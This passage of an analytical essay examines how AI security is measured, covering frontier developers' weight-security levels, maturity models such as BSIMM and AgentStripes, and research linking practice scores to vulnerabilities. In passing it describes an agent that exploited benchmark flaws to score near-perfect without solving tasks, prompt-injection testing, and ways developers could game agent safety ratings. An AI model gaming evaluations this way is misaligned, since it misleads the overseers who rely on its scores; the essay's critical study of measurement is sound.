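*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analyst's essay from mid-2026, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, but notes that Anthropic limits outgoing data through its network, while SL4 requires limits in hardware. Less is public about OpenAI. Its safety framework requires extra security for models that reach its "Critical" risk threshold, even if the company never releases them, but the essay calls the details vague or missing. The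 SL3 estimate is the analyst's own judgement, and the essay doesn't score any developer against RAND's full list of controls.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 companies' policies cover the security of model weights. These policies describe what companies intend to do, and there is less evidence of what they have done. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises a study of 16 companies' voluntary commitments, which gave them an average score of 17 per cent for weight security and gave 11 of them zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights well but keep the details secret.

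Recent incidents also show why a description of a control isn't enough. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, but it does not report any theft of weights. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

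The same report revealed that filters against bioweapons misuse had not run on the platforms people used to give feedback on Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted 11 months and affected about 50,000 people. These filters don't prevent weight theft, but an assessor who relied on interviews in 2025 could easily have given Anthropic full credit for them.

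Outsiders have publicly checked little of this security work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Since April, a trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request these reviews and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The reviews are a useful safeguard, but a reviewer can assess a report's reasoning without trying to break into the systems that hold the weights.

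Secrecy is partly justified, because some details could help attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some material for this reason. All full-time employees, the board and the trust receive the complete version, but the public cannot check the omitted parts.

Seven reviewers graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's index, relying on public material and a questionnaire that only five of the developers answered. None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about protecting model weights, so Anthropic's C+, the highest overall grade, is weak evidence of how hard its models would be to steal.

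### Why a small pool is hard to anonymise

BSIMM can publish how many firms carry out each activity because readers usually can't tell which firms those are. With only a few developers, the totals can reveal individual answers. If five take part and everyone knows which five, a count of zero or five reveals every developer's answer, even if the assessor publishes only the counts.

| Published result | What someone can work out |
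|---|---|
| 0 of 5 or 5 of 5 | Anyone knows every developer's answer |
| 1 of 5 | The developer with the control knows that the other four lack it |
| 4 of 5 | The developer without the control knows that the other four have it |
| 2 of 5, then 3 of 6 when another developer joins | Anyone can guess that the newcomer has the control |

Public statements make it easier to identify which developers lack a control. If the count is 1 of 5 and one developer has already announced that it uses the control, everyone knows that the other four don't. Besides embarrassing developers, the results could help attackers, which is more serious. If a report showed that none of the five limits outgoing data through hardware, an intelligence service would know to concentrate on their software.

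A study of all nine developers would at least avoid the sampling error that affects the AISec Study's sample of ten organisations.

### What a workable study would need

The assessor should not be a competitor or sell security services to the developers. It might be a government agency or an independent body that the developers agree to admit. RAND has examined how agencies and industry consortia run compliance regimes in other high-risk industries, and those regimes could serve as templates. The assessor would need to inspect records and test defences as well as interview staff. One possible test is to place a dummy file the size of a real model among the weights and try to steal it.

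Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The forum is too close to its members to assess them, but it could help write the definitions.

Those definitions would have to be more exact than the Frontier Model Forum's present advice. Its *Foundational Security Practices* recommends several layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. A developer might protect its weights with a password and a hardware key, but let one administrator reset both. One assessor might count two layers and another only one, since an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can get past both. A shared definition could count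 layers as separate only if no single account or flaw can defeat them all. It should also specify the attacker that the layers are supposed to stop.

The assessor could publish broad bands, such as "at least five of the nine" and "fewer than five", instead of exact counts. The bands would hide most individual answers, but they would also hide which developer is weakest, and a thief who would be satisfied with any leading model will look for that developer. Each developer should therefore receive a full private report, and the assessor should tell a responsible government agency in confidence about any developer that falls below an agreed level. The public results could be published some months later, after the developers have had time to fix the worst gaps.

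## What a maturity score does and does not show about security

A maturity score measures security only if it is reliable and valid. It is reliable if another assessor would give the same organisation the same score. It is valid as a measure of security if organisations with higher scores have fewer or less serious security failures. Suppose two assessors independently score 50 banks and agree on every one. Their scores are reliable, but if criminals break into the high-scoring banks as often as the low-scoring ones, the scores aren't valid.

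Poor reliability also makes validity harder to demonstrate. If random errors reduce the correlation between the two assessors' scores to 0.5, even a perfect correlation between the banks' real practices and their security failures would appear as only about 0.7, the square root of 0.5.

### Whether another assessor would give the same score

Few maturity models have published evidence of reliability. Naik and colleagues developed AgentStripes, which rates released versions of AI agents rather than organisations. They found no other maturity model for agents that reports how often its assessors agree. Among the older software schemes they compared with AgentStripes, including BSIMM and SAMM, they say only OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that checks open-source projects for security practices, reports figures on agreement between reviewers.

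AgentStripes rates an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. A program first compiles a dossier of up to 90,000 characters from the agent's code and documentation. Three language-model judges then rate the agent from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities, such as limiting each run and requiring a person to approve actions with real effects. Fixed rules convert the median ratings into a number of stripes. A low rating on certain basic or safety capabilities keeps the agent at 0 or 1 stripes, however high its total score.

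Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents. When a new panel of judges rated the same dossiers, 27 of the 30 levels were unchanged. Some of this agreement could have come from chance, since both panels put about two-thirds of the agents at one stripe. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.79.

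A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Naik and colleagues had changed the program that compiled the dossiers, so for 22 of the agents they could also compare panels that had seen different evidence. The panels' levels matched for only 11 of the 22 agents. Chance alone would have produced about ten matches, so kappa was 0.09.

When both panels rated a capability, 84 per cent of the ratings were identical. The levels changed largely because the dossiers left out material. The median dossier contained 11 files, while the median agent folder had more than 130. If the file that set an agent's step limit was not in the dossier, the judges abstained, and AgentStripes reported the lowest level the agent might have. In three cases the program had cut off a project's introductory document before the instructions for running the agent.

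Assessors see only part of an organisation, so its maturity score can depend on whom they interview. One team might meet the data scientist who checks new training labels, while another might speak only to her manager, who may describe the checks more favourably. Two equally careful teams could therefore give the same organisation different scores. Having two assessors rate the same interviews would not reveal this problem, because both would be using the same evidence. A full test would send two teams to the same organisations and let each choose its own interviewees and records.

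The AgentStripes figures can't be applied directly to human assessors. Nearly all the judges were the same language model, so they may have agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. The levels also depend on cut-offs that Naik and colleagues chose by judgement. Lowering the required rating for safety capabilities from 2 to 1 would change 13 of the 30 levels, with every judge's rating unchanged.

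### The argument in "No Security Meter for AI"

BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that a developer could not make its AI secure by getting the highest possible score on a security benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, because benchmarks fail to measure AI security. It also argues that software security moved from testing products to measuring processes, and that a similar move will probably work for AI. But BIML denies that this would produce a security meter, an instrument that shows how secure a system is. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called the paper a good report. McGraw (2026) repeated the argument in a November talk, also titled *No Security Meter for AI*.

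BIML's case against benchmarks begins with capabilities, which should be easier to measure than security. Buntz (2026) describes in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* an agent built to exploit flaws in eight benchmarks. It scored 100 per cent on six of them without solving any tasks, about 98 per cent on the seventh and 73 per cent on the eighth. BIML describes all eight results as near-perfect, which overstates the last one. Some benchmarks give credit even to agents that don't try to cheat. ddkang points out in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that one benchmark marks 38 per cent of its airline tasks as correct for an agent that does nothing.

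These results show that a high score can be meaningless, but the eight benchmarks tested capabilities, and their designers may be able to fix the flaws. Fixing a security benchmark would still leave a problem, because attackers aren't limited to the attacks it contains. If a bank's chatbot resists 98 of 100 known prompt injections, its developers have learned that two attacks work, but a criminal can invent others. Security also depends on the whole system. The same chatbot becomes more dangerous when the bank connects it to the payment system, although the model's benchmark score stays the same. BIML's claim that benchmarks don't work is too strong, since failing a security benchmark is good evidence of a weakness, which is useful to know, even though passing one is poor evidence of security.

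BIML's history of software security is broadly right. Over 30 years, specialists moved from attacking finished programs to analysing code and designs, and then to assessing organisations' whole security programmes with BSIMM. BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on penetration testing and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory it has set aside. Most AI security specialists now talk about prompt injection and red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave.

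However, firms adopted process measures without giving up testing, as the popularity of outside penetration testers among BSIMM firms shows. The spread of BSIMM shows only that firms found it useful, perhaps because they wanted a common vocabulary or an argument for a larger budget. BSIMM can provide both even if its scores don't predict break-ins.

A similar move is more likely to work for AI if there is enough established practice to observe. In an episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that BIML released 12 days before the paper, McGraw asked Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud who had helped with BSIMM, whether there was. Venables thought the field was probably "on the cusp" of being ready. He mostly cited published frameworks and standards, so McGraw clarified that he was asking about teams inside companies. Venables then cited banks, which have had teams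 to validate their models since before generative AI, but said such organisation was rare elsewhere.

An AI version of BSIMM could start with a few banks, much as BSIMM started with nine firms, but it would mainly describe banks' practices. Many other firms may have few practices to record, since Black Duck found in BSIMM15 that most participants had not yet worked out where AI exposed them to attack.

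Process measures could also "work" in the sense that companies widely use them, or that they help prevent security failures. Wide use seems likely, since several organisations already publish AI maturity models. BIML's history provides no evidence that the measures help prevent failures.

BIML is right that a process measure would not be a security meter, because a meter's reading should fall when a system becomes less secure. Suppose a bank starts reviewing all its training code and, in the same month, lets its chatbot make payments. The reviews raise the bank's practice score, even though the chatbot's new ability may have made the bank easier to steal from.

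### Practice scores and vulnerabilities in conventional software

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) and *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) tested whether software projects with higher practice scores have fewer vulnerabilities. Both used Scorecard, which has 18 checks for practices such as code review. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average. Both studies examined packages, which are reusable pieces of software that other programs depend on.

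| | Zahan and colleagues | Zahan and Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages, all with reported vulnerabilities | 146,951 JavaScript packages |
| Main outcome | Vulnerabilities reported at any time | Vulnerabilities open at the time of the study, including those in dependencies |
| Other factors taken into account | None | Age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies |
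| Result for packages with higher scores | More vulnerabilities (0.5 per extra point) | Fewer open vulnerabilities |

The first result doesn't mean that security practices do harm. The score accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and popular packages attract more people who look for flaws. Scorecard also measured the previous 90 days of activity, whereas the vulnerabilities could be years old, so a project that had ten vulnerabilities in 2018 and then improved its practices would have both a high score and a high count. The sample left out every package without a reported vulnerability, so it could not show whether good practices help a package avoid them altogether.

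Zahan and Williams corrected much of this. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open and used regression to allow for differences between packages. They also matched packages with above-median scores to similar packages with lower scores. In both analyses, higher scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities.

The size of the effect is less clear. Zahan and Williams interpret the regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But their model predicts the logarithm of the count, so the coefficient would normally mean that each extra point multiplies the expected count by *e*^−1.4, or about 0.25. For a package expected to have 20 vulnerabilities, one extra point would reduce the expected number to 18.6 on their interpretation and to about 5 on the usual one.

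The result may also be partly circular. One of Scorecard's checks deducts a point for each open vulnerability, up to ten. Zahan and Williams describe the total score as an average of all 18 checks and don't mention removing this one. For most of the packages, only about ten checks produced a score, and under Scorecard's weights the vulnerability check would make up 13 per cent of the total (7.5 ÷ 57.5). If the check was included, a package with ten open vulnerabilities would score 1.3 points lower than one with identical practices and no open vulnerabilities. This is a large difference, because about 90 per cent of the packages scored 3.6 or less.

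The results for individual practices avoid this circularity but raise another doubt. In the matched comparison, packages that declared a licence had fewer vulnerabilities. A licence can't remove flaws from code, so it's more likely that careful maintainers both add licences and look after security. That carefulness could also explain some of the apparent benefit of other practices, since the researchers could match packages only on characteristics they had measured. Packages with code review had more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers found them.

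Zahan and Williams also measured how long packages kept using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version was available. The average was almost three years. In the matched comparison, packages with higher scores took about 75 days longer to update than the others, but the regression associated higher scores with faster updates. Higher scores were associated with faster updates in larger, newer projects and slower updates in smaller, older ones, where Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may add to the workload. Only 15 per cent of the packages had data on this outcome.

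The second study somewhat supports the idea that better practices are associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but it is weak evidence about BSIMM scores. It covers open-source packages, while BSIMM covers whole companies. It also counts known vulnerabilities, many of which attackers never exploit.

### The missing evidence for machine learning

No published study appears to have compared maturity or practice scores with security failures in machine-learning systems. Naik and colleagues say they have not validated the AgentStripes levels, and they advise against using a level to predict incidents or to decide whether an agent is fit to deploy.

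Researchers would need a very large sample to find a link by counting attacks, because practitioners so rarely report attacks specific to machine learning. Suppose that, over the course of a study, such attacks succeed against 4 per cent of low-scoring organisations and 2 per cent of high-scoring ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need

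*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

organisations in each group. The total of about 2,300 is roughly 20 times the number of firms in BSIMM's sixteenth edition.

Counting reported attacks would also make organisations that don't monitor their models look safer. A bank that watches its fraud model closely might discover three poisoning attempts, while a bank with no monitoring would report none.

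Researchers could avoid both problems by attacking the systems themselves, with the owners' permission. Naik and colleagues propose such a test for agents. They would compare agents kept at a low level because they fail the safety rules with agents that have similar total scores but pass. If the rules identify real weaknesses, the first group should commit more violations under attack. The smallest difference they consider important is ten percentage points. Detecting it would require far fewer systems than a study of natural attacks.

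Even a valid score could soon be out of date. Venables pointed out on the podcast that companies generally test conventional software when they change it, but need to test AI systems continuously because the systems' behaviour can drift. An AgentStripes result applies to one release only, and after 12 months assessors must repeat the assessment before anyone relies on the result again. BSIMM's 42-month limit is too long for a claim about a particular model, though it may be reasonable for a firm's general habits.

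### Objections to scores based on observed practice

Firms that volunteer for an assessment are not typical, which affects validity as well as observation rates. If nearly all the firms in a pool take security seriously, their scores and failure rates will vary less than those of firms in general, and a real link between the two will be harder to detect. One defense of BSIMM is that it was never meant to represent typical firms. McGraw said on the podcast that the model was meant to reflect what the world's best security teams were doing. This defense works well for the original nine firms but is less convincing for the present pool, because firms now join by paying for an assessment. Selection matters less when a firm compares its own results over time, because that comparison doesn't depend on the rest of the pool.

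Another objection is that firms may imitate one another's ineffective habits. Black Duck says BSIMM differs from models written by committees because multiple organisations perform every activity in it. This isn't strictly true, because new activities are added before any firm has been observed performing them. Even when multiple organisations do perform an activity, that shows only that it is practicable. Firms are likely to stop paying for useless work only if they can see its results. A firm can count the flaws its code scanner finds, but it can't easily tell whether its checks on training data have deterred an attacker.

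An activity can also stay common after it has lost its value. Cycode cites a survey by New Relic in which 94 per cent of technology decision-makers rated AI-written code above human code at review time. In the same survey, 82 per cent reported a failure in a live system tied to AI-written code in the previous six months. Cycode infers that code review is no longer a sign of maturity. The figures don't establish this, because a company that makes thousands of changes could have one failure even if its reviewers prevented hundreds of others. They do suggest that assessors should ask what reviewers find, as well as whether reviews take place.

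Firms may also pursue a high score instead of security, especially if customers or executives reward it. Naik and colleagues describe several ways to do this with an AI agent. A developer could set an enormous step limit so that each run technically has one, add an approval step that approves everything by default, or document safeguards that don't exist. Automated checks can be manipulated too. Zahan and colleagues cite a 2022 warning that attackers could forge a code repository's history to make it look older and add well-known contributors.

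Assessors can respond by demanding evidence that is hard to fake. AgentStripes gives at most two stripes for code and documents alone. To earn more, a developer must show its safeguards working in actual runs, repeat every test at least five times and pass each time. The tests for prompt injection include at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen. An approval step that approves everything should fail. But Naik and colleagues acknowledge that fabricated records could earn up to four stripes, and they have not yet given any agent more than two. Requiring stricter evidence also makes an assessment more expensive, so firms might require it only for the few safeguards whose failure would do the most damage.

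The commercial objection is that assessors who sell remedies, as Black Duck and UltraViolet do, benefit from finding gaps. They may also benefit from giving generous scores, because a satisfied client is more likely to come back. Both pressures can act at once, since an assessor could give a generous total and still list the gaps that its own products fill. McGraw has also had commercial ties to the field, including a seat on Cigital's board and an advisory role at Black Duck. But he and BIML deny that any score is a security meter, a position that doesn't help a company sell scores.

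A commercial interest doesn't make a count wrong, and few others may be willing to collect the data every year. Readers can use the published counts to check some of the seller's claims, such as the rises Black Duck reported in BSIMM16. They can't check the assessors' decisions about individual firms, which are confidential, but a client can check the decisions about itself by hiring a second assessor with nothing else to sell. The second assessor would choose new interviewees and records and rate a random sample of the activities without seeing the first results. If the first assessor had reported ten gaps in that sample and the second found good evidence that the client already carried out six of those activities, the client should resolve the disagreement before buying any remedies.
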